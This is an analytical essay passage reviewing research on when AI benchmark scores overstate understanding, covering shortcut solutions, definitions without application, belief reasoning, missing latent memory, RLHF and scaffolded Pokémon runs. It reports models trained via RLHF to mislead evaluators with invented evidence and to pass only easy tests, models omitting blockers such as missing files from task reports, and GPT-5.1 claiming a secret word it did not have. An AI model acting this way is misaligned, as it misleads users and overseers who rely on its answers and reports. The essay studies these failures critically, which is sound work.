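These results do not show that models generally miss unstated requirements. In a broader test of 14 models, average accuracy was 84.2% when a hidden requirement applied, but it fell to 61.5% when something had to be present at the destination, as with the car wash. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy in the broader test by 9 points without improving its selectivity on the pairs, so the prompt may only have made the model more cautious.

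### Guessing and searching on science benchmarks

On harder problems, a model can propose an answer and check it without deriving it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) calls this "solution hacking". The paper counts a solution as invalid if it reaches the right answer but replaces an essential step of the intended reasoning with a shortcut. A valid method that differs from the official one doesn't count as a shortcut.

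In one example, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulphate, confirmed that the percentage matched and stopped. It never calculated the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), so it had not ruled them out. In another example, a model had to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope, got stuck and wrote that it had seen the answer before.

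To find such cases, Ren and colleagues had experts with doctorates label 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They used the labels to refine the instructions for three AI judges, which then voted on 3,528 solutions by eleven models. The judges did not see the official answers, and no model judged its own work.

The judges flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions. Counting only the strongest version in each model family, the shares were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%. These figures include solutions with wrong answers, although the definition requires a right answer. The share of right answers that the judges flagged is a better measure of how much shortcuts inflate scores. The table covers the competition problems and Humanity's Last Exam together.

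| Model | Right answers | Share of those flagged | Right and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 had the most correct answers of the eleven models but fell to third after the researchers removed the flagged ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from fifth to second. Gemini may have benefited from being one of the judges, because its solutions were flagged only if both other judges agreed. However, in a separate comparison, a single outside judge also flagged only 13.4% of its solutions. In that comparison, newer GPT and Gemini versions used fewer shortcuts than older ones, while Claude Opus improved up to version 4.7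 and got worse with 4.8.

Most of the shortcuts involved recalling or guessing a formula or an answer. Numerical search made up 9.1% of the shortcuts in mathematics and 1.4% in physics and chemistry.

The rates are uncertain, because the judges agreed with the experts on only about 75% of solutions. They missed 39% of the solutions that the experts considered invalid and wrongly flagged 17% of the valid ones. With those error rates, the judges would flag too many solutions whenever fewer than about 30% were really invalid. The threshold is probably lower in practice, because the researchers deliberately included extra suspicious solutions in the sample. The low rates for the best models could therefore be too high or too low, although Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds on the basis of the missed solutions.

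What counts as a shortcut is also debatable. In the paper's main example from mathematics, the task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby primes until the product matched. Ren and colleagues call this invalid because it bypasses the intended number theory. But a whole number can be factored into primes in only one way, so a matching product proves that the answer is correct and unique. The task is only to find the primes, so searching is a valid method. The thallium solution is different because its check did not rule out other candidates.

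### What happened when models had to show a derivation

Ren and colleagues also told three of the models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to decline problems they couldn't solve rigorously. The strictest instruction required a model to plan its derivation and mark each key step as derived or guessed. The share of right answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share that were right and not flagged fell from 34.7% to 31.3%. The models declined 22.5% of the problems.

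More than half of the 8.2 lost points came from flagged solutions, but 3.4 came from answers that the judges would have accepted. A milder instruction, which explained the grading rule and permitted legitimate enumeration, lowered the score by only 1.7 points. The share of correct, unflagged answers rose slightly, to 35.1%.

Ren and colleagues argue that if the models had been able to derive the answers they had guessed, that share should have risen much more. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because a model that declines a problem might have solved it if it had tried. On competition mathematics, the share rose from 51.9% to 56.2% when the instruction required proof that the answer was the only possible one. So the models were at least sometimes guessing answers they could have derived, which means that taking a shortcut does not always show that the ability is missing.

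### Right answers with a false step

A solution can also take the intended route but make a mistake that happens not to affect the answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, looked for such mistakes in solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Each model answered every question once, giving 237 solutions. Of these, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but contained a false step. Those 24 were 16% of the solutions with right answers.

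This figure can't be compared with the share of shortcuts, because Yeadon and colleagues counted false statements and did not penalise a plausible claim for lacking a proof. A correctly remembered formula would therefore pass their check but might fail the one for shortcuts. A genuine derivation with a harmless slip would fail their check but might pass the one for shortcuts.

The figure of 24 is also uncertain. Physicists' verdicts on whether a solution contained an error matched those from a debate between two AI models in only 79% of the cases reviewed by both, and the lead author had to settle 16 of the 24 labels. The researchers also checked 99 questions closely and found that 16 had an official answer that was wrong or physically impossible.

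The main experiment tested whether AI monitors find errors more easily when they know the right answer. Eight monitors did catch more errors in solutions with wrong answers, where their detection rate rose by 30 percentage points. They did no better on right answers with a false step. When the researchers told seven of the monitors that a solution's wrong answer was correct, the share of faulty solutions they flagged fell by 66 points. The monitors were partly comparing answers instead of checking the reasoning, so they were compensating as well. (A convincing explanation can also sway a grader.)

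### The same puzzles as text and as images

Asking a model for its rule as well as its answer can expose substitution in either direction. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using 480 tasks from ConceptARC, a simpler set of grid puzzles related to ARC-AGI-1. They gave the models each puzzle either as an image or as rows of digits that stood for colours.

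In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Given the puzzle as digits, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, then by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples but failed on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the second-smallest of the least common numbers and happened to be right.

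| | Right grids, text | Share of those with an unintended or wrong rule | Right grids, images | Intended rule, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People got 73% of the grids right when shown images, and about 7% of their right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. o3 scored slightly higher than people when given the grids as text and far lower when given images. The rules it stated suggest that it grasped the intended ideas less well than its text score implies, but better than its image score implies. With images, the models often worked out the rule but couldn't produce the exact grid, and they had trouble even reading the grid's size.

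The comparison with people is uncertain because Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's right answers. If all those rules were unintended, the human figure would be 26%, close to o3's. Nobody has tested whether people given digits would use the same numerical tricks. A stated rule may also differ from how the model solved the puzzle, although the rule and the grid agreed in more than 90% of the cases the researchers examined.

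These models date from 2025, and the original puzzles have been public since 2023. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège et al., 2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids, and gave them to open models as text. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A model that got 63% of grids right would solve all ten in only about 1% of puzzles if its errors were random, and in 63% if it either knew a puzzle's rule perfectly or failed completely. The actual figure suggests that the models often have a rule that works on most grids but not all.

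Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' internal representations grouped puzzles by operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, even when the puzzles looked different. This is evidence that models form real abstractions, though not always the concepts, such as "inside and outside", that the designers intended.

### Proofs that no model could have remembered

The strongest evidence that models can reason comes from mathematics. In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that nobody had proved before, and computers checked the proofs. The models can't have recalled these proofs, because the proofs did not exist yet. Guessing the conclusions would not have helped either, because a proof checker accepts each step only if it follows from the axioms or from earlier results.

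The models may have borrowed ideas from similar proofs, as mathematicians do, and they may have tried many approaches and discarded the failures. Such a search does not make the result less valid, because the finished proof rules out every alternative, which the lucky guess about thallium did not do.

Search does affect what the proof shows about reliability. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in 1% of its attempts. With a checker and 500 independent attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one. Without a checker, a user who asks once will get an invalid proof 99% of the time. Search helps here because the checker can recognise a valid proof, but many tasks have no such checker, including reading an X-ray or noticing that the car has to be at the car wash.

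Proving a new theorem shows that a model can produce a long, original chain of valid reasoning with the tools and human guidance it had. It is not evidence about the model's vision or common sense. It also doesn't show how the model got its other scores, since a model that can prove a new theorem may still fix a well-known bug from memory.

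## Fluent prose in place of understanding

Unlike proof checkers, people judge most of what language models write partly by whether it is clear, confident and well organised. This works fairly well with human writers. Someone who can explain in her own words why bridges need expansion joints probably understands the reason, because a person has few other ways to come up with the explanation.

A language model can produce an explanation another way, by imitating the style of the vast number of human explanations it has learned from. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) calls it a fallacy to infer good thinking from good language, a mistake people made even with Eliza, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s. The paper also warns against the reverse mistake of concluding that a model is a poor model of language because it reasons badly.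 *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes a similar pair of errors. Some people take a fluent style as evidence that a model understands as a person does, while others take next-token prediction as proof that it understands nothing.

### Knowing a language and using it

Mahowald and colleagues distinguish two kinds of linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. It lets an English speaker write "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" rather than "is asleep", even though the nearest noun, "bedroom", is singular. Functional competence is the ability to use language to get things done, which also takes reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

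Language models are good at handling the form of phrases like "the better the syntax, the better the semantics". But some models that handled the form well had trouble inferring from the phrase that if the syntax is better, the semantics must be better too.

Language models developed formal competence before functional competence. Given the opening "The meaning of life is", OpenAI's early model GPT-2 continued in grammatical English that made little sense. Formal competence also takes surprisingly little data. One model, trained on about as much language as a child might hear, scored 86% on BLiMP, a test of telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, compared with 89% for people. In 2024 Mahowald and colleagues judged functional competence to be patchy by comparison. Part of that judgment is now out of date, since models that prove new theorems are clearly not weak at formal reasoning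 in general.

The case for separating language from reasoning comes from studies of the human brain. People with global aphasia have lost nearly all their language, usually after a stroke, but some can still play chess, do sums and work out causes. According to Xie and Alanwar, some can also do algebra and reason about other people's minds. In brain scans, the areas that respond when people read or listen don't respond when they do arithmetic or logic.

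Aphasia shows that thought can survive without language, but the worry about models is that they produce fluent language without thought. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) also objects that two abilities may use different brain areas in adults without having developed separately, and that language may influence much of our thinking. These are fair objections to a theory of the mind, but the distinction between language and thought is still useful for testing models if a model can do well at one kind of task and badly at the other.

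*Agentic Large Language Models* reports an experiment in which GPT-4 had to decode short messages written in a simple code. It got 51% right when the original sentence was a likely piece of English, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. A person who knew the code would apply the same steps to both. GPT-4 seems to have relied partly on guessing a likely sentence, which produces a fluent message whether or not it is correct.

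### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Teachers accept a good definition as evidence of understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and make the same mistake with every haiku.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a formal argument. It represents a way of understanding a concept as a function f that labels each relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct function is f*, and Fₕ is the set of functions that people actually hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions such that anyone in Fₕ who answers them all correctly must hold f*, so an exam made of keystones can show that a person understands the concept.

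Models have their own set of functions, Fₗ. If Fₗ includes misunderstandings that no person has, a model can answer the keystone questions correctly even though its function is not f*. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were supposedly only façades.

The test covered seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, with the definition of each concept as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to decide whether something was an example of the concept (classify), produce an example that met certain conditions (generate), and change a text so that it became an example or stopped being one (edit). GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised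 that the word didn't rhyme.

The paper reports its results as "potemkin rates", which are easy to misread. For classification, where guessing is right half the time, the rate is double the share of wrong answers, so a rate of 1 means the model did no better than chance. The last three columns below show the rates as shares of wrong answers.

| Task | Reported rate | Wrong answers | Best model | Worst model |
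|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | about 28% | 24% | 33% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% | 29% | 52% |

These are still a lot of mistakes for models that had just given a correct definition. But Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure whether people show the same gap. They give examples of mistakes that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make. The examples are convincing for rhyme schemes but less so for psychology, where the models had to judge whether posts from a Reddit forum showed biases such as the sunk cost fallacy, which means persisting with something because of the money, time or effort already put into it. Two people who define the fallacy equally well could easily disagree about a post.

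Students also recite definitions they can't apply, which is why exams include exercises. Mancoridis and colleagues accept this point, so they tried a stricter keystone that required some correct classifications as well as the definition. They checked whether the model could then answer ten more questions about the same concept. The stricter keystone helped only a little.

This result suggests that a few correct answers from a model are weaker evidence of understanding than a few from a student. But if each model had fully grasped some concepts and completely missed others, a few extra questions would have screened out the missed concepts, and its results on the rest would have risen sharply. They didn't, so the mistakes were probably scattered across many concepts, which looks more like unreliability than like reciting definitions without understanding them. Ten correct answers in a row is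 also a demanding standard, since a model that is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would meet it in only 60% of cases.

Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, to classify what they had written. On average the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time (the paper's scores are again double the error rate), but GPT-4o did so 32% of the time and o3-mini less than 2%. The paper attributes potemkins partly to such incoherence. Incoherence can't explain all of them, because DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself only 2% of the time and still got 52% of the editing tasks wrong.

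A second, automatic test had models write new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answer them, and grade their own answers. In one case, a Claude model correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then marked its answer wrong. The reported rate is 0.62, which the paper calls a lower bound. The reasoning is that an unexpected grade means the model made a mistake somewhere. That supports a lower bound of 31% on the share of items with a mistake, but 0.62 is twice that, so it isn't a lower bound on that share.

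All these models are now outdated, and newer ones may do much better. A correct definition was poor evidence that these models could use the concept, and that conclusion doesn't depend on the exact rates.

### Knowing what someone believes

A similar gap appears when models reason about people. Suppose Anna's train has been cancelled and nobody has told her. A tester can ask whether Anna knows about the cancellation, whether she will go to the station, and whether going would be reasonable. The first question tests whether the model recognises what Anna believes, and the other two test whether it can use that to predict and judge what she does.

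*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) used SimpleToM, a benchmark that tests whether a model can recognise a character's belief, predict the character's behaviour and judge that behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, recognised the belief 99.4% of the time, but predicted the behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time and judged it correctly only 26.2% of the time. Its overall score was the average of the three, 51.5%, which is more than 20 points from each of them.

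Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would have scored 50%. A model that lacked the ability to apply beliefs should have scored near that. Llama scored well below it, so something was leading it to the wrong answer. It may have predicted what people would do if they knew everything in the story. It would then predict that Anna would go home, although it had just answered that she didn't know about the train.

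Reminding the model of the person's mental state raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 63.2%. This suggests that the model had some of the knowledge it needed but wasn't using it. However, the reminder also does part of the task for the model, and 63.2% is only 13 points above chance. Showing Llama a solved question from a related scenario raised behaviour prediction to 66.0% but lowered its judgement score from 26.2% to 14.0%, so the example may have taught it something narrower than how to apply a belief.

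The gap varied by benchmark. For the three models, it was 21 to 72 points on SimpleToM but at most 8.5 points on another benchmark, and on a third, the Qwen model did better at applying beliefs than at recognising them. All three models were open and fairly small, so the results are weak evidence about the best current models.

### A number nobody is thinking of

Conversation can also make a model seem to have a memory it lacks. When a person says "I'm thinking of a number between 1 and 10", they have a number in mind. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the same is true of a model.

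Researchers asked models to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. Next came a standard reply that the model had thought of one, then a single question, such as "Is it 4?" They asked about each of the ten numbers 200 times, always in a new conversation.

A person might choose 7 in 60% of games, 3 in 30% and 5 in 10%. If she answers honestly, she will say yes to "Is it 7?" 60% of the time, to "Is it 3?" 30% of the time and to "Is it 5?" 10% of the time. These rates add up to 100% whatever her preferences, because she chooses exactly one number in each game. In symbols, the sum of P(yes | i) over all numbers i must equal 1.

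For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was 0.045 or less, meaning they said no to practically everything. (The paper lists one sum as −0.005, which is impossible and presumably an error.) Each denial sounds natural, since a person would also say no nine times out of ten, so nobody who asked only one question would notice anything odd.

Three models appeared to pass, with sums between 0.98 and 1.2. The result for one of them, a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, did not hold when Huang and colleagues varied the range.

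| Range of numbers | Sum of "yes" rates (should be 1) |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0 |
| 1 to 3 | 2.18 |
| 1 to 10 | 1.09 |
| 1 to 20 | 0.08 |

When the model had two numbers to choose from, it said no to both. Its near-perfect score with ten numbers was a coincidence, partly due to it saying yes to 7 about 60% of the time. A model could even get a perfect score without remembering any number, by always saying yes to 7 and no to everything else. Passing this test therefore doesn't show that a model has a memory, though failing it can show that the memory is missing.

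Huang and colleagues' second experiment is weaker evidence. They asked two models to think of an object, then asked up to 250 questions about whether it was heavier, longer or harder than something else. GPT-4o-mini always contradicted itself, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o answered all 250 consistently in 13.5% of games. The researchers attribute the contradictions to the models not having stored an object. However, when they kept telling GPT-4o what the object was and gave it the correct rankings, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games, so most of the failures must have had some other cause, such as mistakes in comparing things.

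In a third experiment, models had to choose four numbers silently and follow a magician's routine that always ends with two particular numbers matching. Most models that answered straight away almost never got a match, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, got one every time. It could do this without having remembered any numbers, because the trick works with any four, so a model can pick them at the end and work through the steps in writing. Huang and colleagues make the same point and describe the written reasoning as a way around the missing memory.

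The word game hangman produces the same illusion. In an example from *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), GPT-5.1 claimed to be thinking of a secret five-letter word and told the player it had no A. When the player asked it to be completely honest, it replied that there was no word and that its earlier claim "was role-play". If the player hadn't asked, the game could have gone on normally, as long as the model found a word that fitted its earlier answers.

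GPT-5.1 had described its own method incorrectly. Models train on text in which many people report what they are thinking or how they worked something out, so a model can learn to write such reports without any access to the process that produced its own answer. GPT-5.1's later confession may be no more reliable. It fits what Huang and colleagues found in other models, but it is also a plausible reply to someone who has asked for honesty. A model's explanation of how it reached a diagnosis or a sum may be correct, but it needs separate evidence.

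### Training models to convince people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train language models on people's ratings of their answers. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict the ratings, and training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If people rate an answer highly for its style, the reward model can learn to give that style high scores.

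Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used two reward models to train a small Llama model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They also trained a small coding model. Then they paid people to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which.

| | Questions, specialised reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
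|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval went up in all three cases, but the share of correct answers barely changed. After training with the specialised reward, the evaluators' error rate was above the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

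The models' arguments had improved even though their answers had not. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending option A and end by defending option B, which revealed the error. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer supported by made-up statistics, commenting, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

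The evaluators had three minutes per question, which gave them little chance to check the arguments against the passages. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,800 words, which would take 16 minutes to read at the typical speed that Xie and Alanwar give, 238 words a minute. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people have to rely largely on the argument they are given. This situation is realistic, since people who rate chatbots online may spend only a minute on each answer, but a patient expert would probably be harder to fool.

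The programming result is less about fluency. Wen and colleagues had noticed that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own, so they rewarded the coding model for passing the two easiest tests of each program. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones. Its programs were also harder to read, so it was not winning people over with clear prose.

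In a control experiment, the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead. The models got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So the reward caused the problem, not this kind of training as such. But developers can't reward correctness in most essays, summaries or advice, because a computer can't check it.

Wen and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. Automatic graders learn similar preferences from people. In a 2023 study, a reward model was trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and a language model trained to earn high scores from it wrote longer answers of lower quality. Replacing human graders with a model therefore doesn't necessarily remove the bias, and may repeat it on a much larger scale.

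### Leaving out what went wrong

Many models now carry out tasks and then report on them, so the user often judges the work by the report. A fluent report can mislead by leaving things out. Suppose someone asks a model to summarize five sales files, and one is missing. A polished summary of the other four looks the same as a complete one unless the model reports the missing file.

Current models have this weakness. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) compared two new models with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The new models did about as well on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the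 models, discusses this under "Blocker Deception".

The name suggests intent, but an omission alone doesn't show it. The model may have hidden the obstacle, or it may have written the kind of report that usually follows a finished task. OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The models could therefore often report an obstacle when told to, much as Llama could often predict behaviour after a reminder. Someone who uses the models without those instructions has to check whether the files were there.

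## Long context, retrieval and tools in place of memory

The instructions that OpenAI added to Codex changed the software around the model, not the model itself. Developers call such software a scaffold or harness, and they also use it to make up for much bigger gaps, the biggest of which is memory. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it learns nothing lasting from a conversation.

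Developers commonly use long contexts in place of lasting memory, and search in place of reliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that both hide the underlying weakness and can mislead people about how soon AGI will arrive.

An AI system can keep information in several places, and each has its own limits.

| Place | What it holds | How long it lasts | Where it fails |
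|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | What the model learned in training | Until developers train it again | Recent or private facts, exact details |
| Context window | The current session | Until the session ends or the window is full | Tasks that last for days or weeks |
| Notes and summaries | Whatever the model wrote down | Until something overwrites them | Anything left out or written down wrongly |
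| Searchable documents | Whatever somebody saved | As long as somebody keeps them | Anything unsaved, or that the search misses |

### A long context instead of lasting memory

The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. The conversation so far and any documents the user supplied must fit within it. If a user introduces several fictional people, one of whom is a botanist, the model can say who the botanist is as long as the introductions remain in the window.

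The AGI definition tests lasting memory by asking such questions in a new session, after 48 hours' worth of other experiences and with tools switched off. GPT-5 scored zero on these tests, but so would any model with fixed weights, an empty context and no tools, because it would have nowhere to keep the botanist's name.

Developers put entire codebases into the context window so that the model does not need to remember them. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this is expensive, can overload the model's attention and does not scale to tasks lasting days or weeks. They give no measurements, but we can estimate the expense from a published log. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026), a hobbyist, qingze, had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 play 2,000 turns of the video game Pokémon FireRed.

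A typical turn added about 1,070 tokens to the history. If the model had kept everything, it would have had to process 1,070 tokens on the first turn, 2,140 on the second and so on. The total after n turns is

1,070 × (1 + 2 + … + n) ≈ 535n²

For 2,000 turns, that is about 2.1 billion tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (June 2026) gives a price of $10 per million input tokens, and qingze paid a tenth of that for text the model had already processed. Keeping the full history would have cost about $2,100, and a game twice as long would have cost four times as much. The run cost $73.50 because the software replaced the history with a short summary every 20 turns. As a result, the model lost every detail it hadn't put in the summary or its notes.

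### Search instead of reliable recall

In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up passages that seem relevant to a question and adds them to the context, and the model uses them to answer. The passages may come from the web or a private database.

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, search hides the fact that models can't reliably recall what they learned in training and have no store of their own experiences. Their definition of AGI tests recall with search switched off. For example, a model asked how Napoleon won his South African campaign should answer that he never fought one. To earn the four points for accurate recall, a model must also keep made-up answers below 5% on a set of short factual questions. GPT-5 earned none of those points.

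Search works well for questions like the one about Napoleon, because people have written down where he fought. It helps less when a user asks for a balance sheet in the new format that the team discussed on Tuesday. A search might find that discussion, but only if a person or the scaffold saved it and something prompts the model to look. A colleague who was at the meeting would use the new format without a reminder. The definition includes a test for this ability, which checks whether a model applies a user's preferences a week later without being told again.

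### What the software supplied in the Pokémon runs

The Pokémon games are a good example of scaffolding because several developers have published what their scaffolds provided. Playing through one takes a person a few dozen hours of exploring towns and caves, fighting battles and solving puzzles. David Hershey of Anthropic set up a public stream of Claude playing Pokémon Red. Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, then built a more elaborate scaffold for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025.

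Zhang's own description, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), and Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), list what the software did.

| What the model did badly | What the software supplied |
|---|---|
| Reading positions from the screen | The player's location and other data from the game's memory, and a grid drawn over each screenshot |
| Remembering where it had been | A text map that filled in as the model explored |
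| Remembering what had happened | A summary about every 100 actions |
| Noticing its own mistakes | A second copy of Gemini that criticised its play every 25 turns |
| Trying new places | A standing instruction to explore |
| Planning routes and solving boulder puzzles | Two more copies of Gemini with specialised instructions |

Some entries in the right-hand column supported a weak ability rather than replacing a missing one. The route planner and the puzzle solver were Gemini itself, working on one problem at a time, and Gemini occasionally solved the boulder puzzles without the specialised copy. The location data and the map, by contrast, gave the model information that it could not reliably get from the screen or remember. *Research Notes*, an account of similar runs with three models, describes the scaffold as papering over a lack of long-term context and executive function.

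Zhang also kept changing the software during that first run, and once told Gemini that it had to talk to a character twice to get a key. A second run had no such help. Zhang told people who thought the map was cheating that human players naturally build a map in their heads, and that the software made up for the model's inability to do so. Because the software supplied the map, Gemini's win could not show that Gemini can build one itself.

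*Gemini 2.5* also reports that changing the Gemini model while keeping the same scaffold strongly affected performance. In a later game, Pokémon Crystal, Gemini 3 Pro reached similar early milestones in roughly half as many turns as Gemini 2.5 Pro with identical software. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent 16,403 turns on one stretch involving a lighthouse because it kept avoiding some pits. Gemini 3 Pro eventually stepped into a pit, which was the way through.

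### Taking the aids away

Later models needed less help. According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026), Gemini finished Pokémon Blue again in early 2026 without the map, the two specialised helpers or the data on walkable squares, though it could still write its own programs to find routes.

Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Continual Harness*, where three sizes of Gemini 3 played the opening part of Pokémon Emerald. In the minimal version, the model received screenshots and a text map of its immediate surroundings and could press the game's buttons, but it had no notes or helpers. In another version, it started from the same point but regularly reviewed its own play and rewrote its instructions, notes, helpers and small programs. The table shows the median share of 31 milestones that each size of model reached, and what the runs cost.

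| Model | Minimal scaffold | Scaffold that the model revised |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | 98%, $215 | 100%, $130 |
| Flash | 77%, $30 | 80%, $42 |
| Flash-Lite | 20%, $11 | 3–13%, similar cost or higher |

The figures for Flash come from the best of three variants, which started with a scaffold from an earlier run. For Pro, the extra software mostly saved money. It made Flash-Lite, the weakest model, worse, so a scaffold can't supply an ability to a model that can't use the scaffold. Every version included the text map, which Karten and colleagues provided to compensate for weak spatial reasoning about images, so their results don't show how Gemini would have done without it.

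The Claude runs are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 got stuck for months in a cave where the player has to push boulders onto switches, apparently because it couldn't see the switches. Hershey gave its successor, Opus 4.7, tools for zooming in and saving screenshots, and allowed longer sequences of button presses. Earlier changes had removed some hints about the graphics and a second Claude that criticised the first. Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. It could see the switches without zooming in, which suggests the new model mattered more than the zoom tool, but nobody reran the older models with the new software.

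Poor vision may not have been the problem. One viewer reported that Opus 4.6 sometimes identified the switch as a possible switch, then classified it as floor decoration. At one point the model wrote a note describing what a switch looked like, which helped it with later puzzles, but it deleted the note while tidying its files.

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra data from the game. Earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with such help. Anthropic did not publish the software, so qingze built a version from the description. Each turn, the model received one screenshot and its own notes, and it could press buttons or rewrite the notes. It won the game's first badge after 1,785 turns.

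Taking away the maps removed one substitute, but Fable 5 still had another, since it evidently knew the game's plot from its training data. According to the log, it wrote a plan on turn 78 to collect an item called Oak's Parcel from a shop in the next town, although the game did not mention the parcel until turn 219. The instructions had told the model not to rely on remembered knowledge of Pokémon.

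As a check, qingze had the same model play Pokémon Crystal, which it seemed to remember less well, with the same software. In 763 turns, including three fresh starts, it never got past the first stretch of road. qingze concludes that Fable 5's fluency depends on how detailed its memory of a game is, not on its vision. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a single run of each game. Crystal is also an older game with a smaller, coarser screen, so vision may well have played a part.

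### Notes and learning in 2026

Models have become better at keeping notes. qingze cites an Anthropic post that compares two Claude models after 14,000 steps of Pokémon. The older model had 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was stuck in the second town. Opus 4.6 had ten files sorted into folders, including a list of lessons from its failures, and had won three badges. Opus 4.7 later solved the same boulder puzzles several times using its notes.

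Anthropic also tested notes in Slay the Spire, a card game. Access to files that persisted between sessions improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as that of Opus 4.8, an older model. Anthropic did not give the underlying scores, so the gain could be large or small. Still, the comparison suggests that using notes well is itself an ability, and that models differ in it.

A model may also rely on a false note over what it currently observes. In an early run by qingze, a small model wrote that all movement directions failed. It relied on this note for more than 1,800 turns, until qingze gave up on the run. Karten and colleagues describe a similar case with Gemini. The model wrote a program for choosing a destination from a menu, deleted the old one, and noted that it must trust the new program's output. But it called the program in the wrong format and was stuck for 1,003 turns,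 or about three and a half hours.

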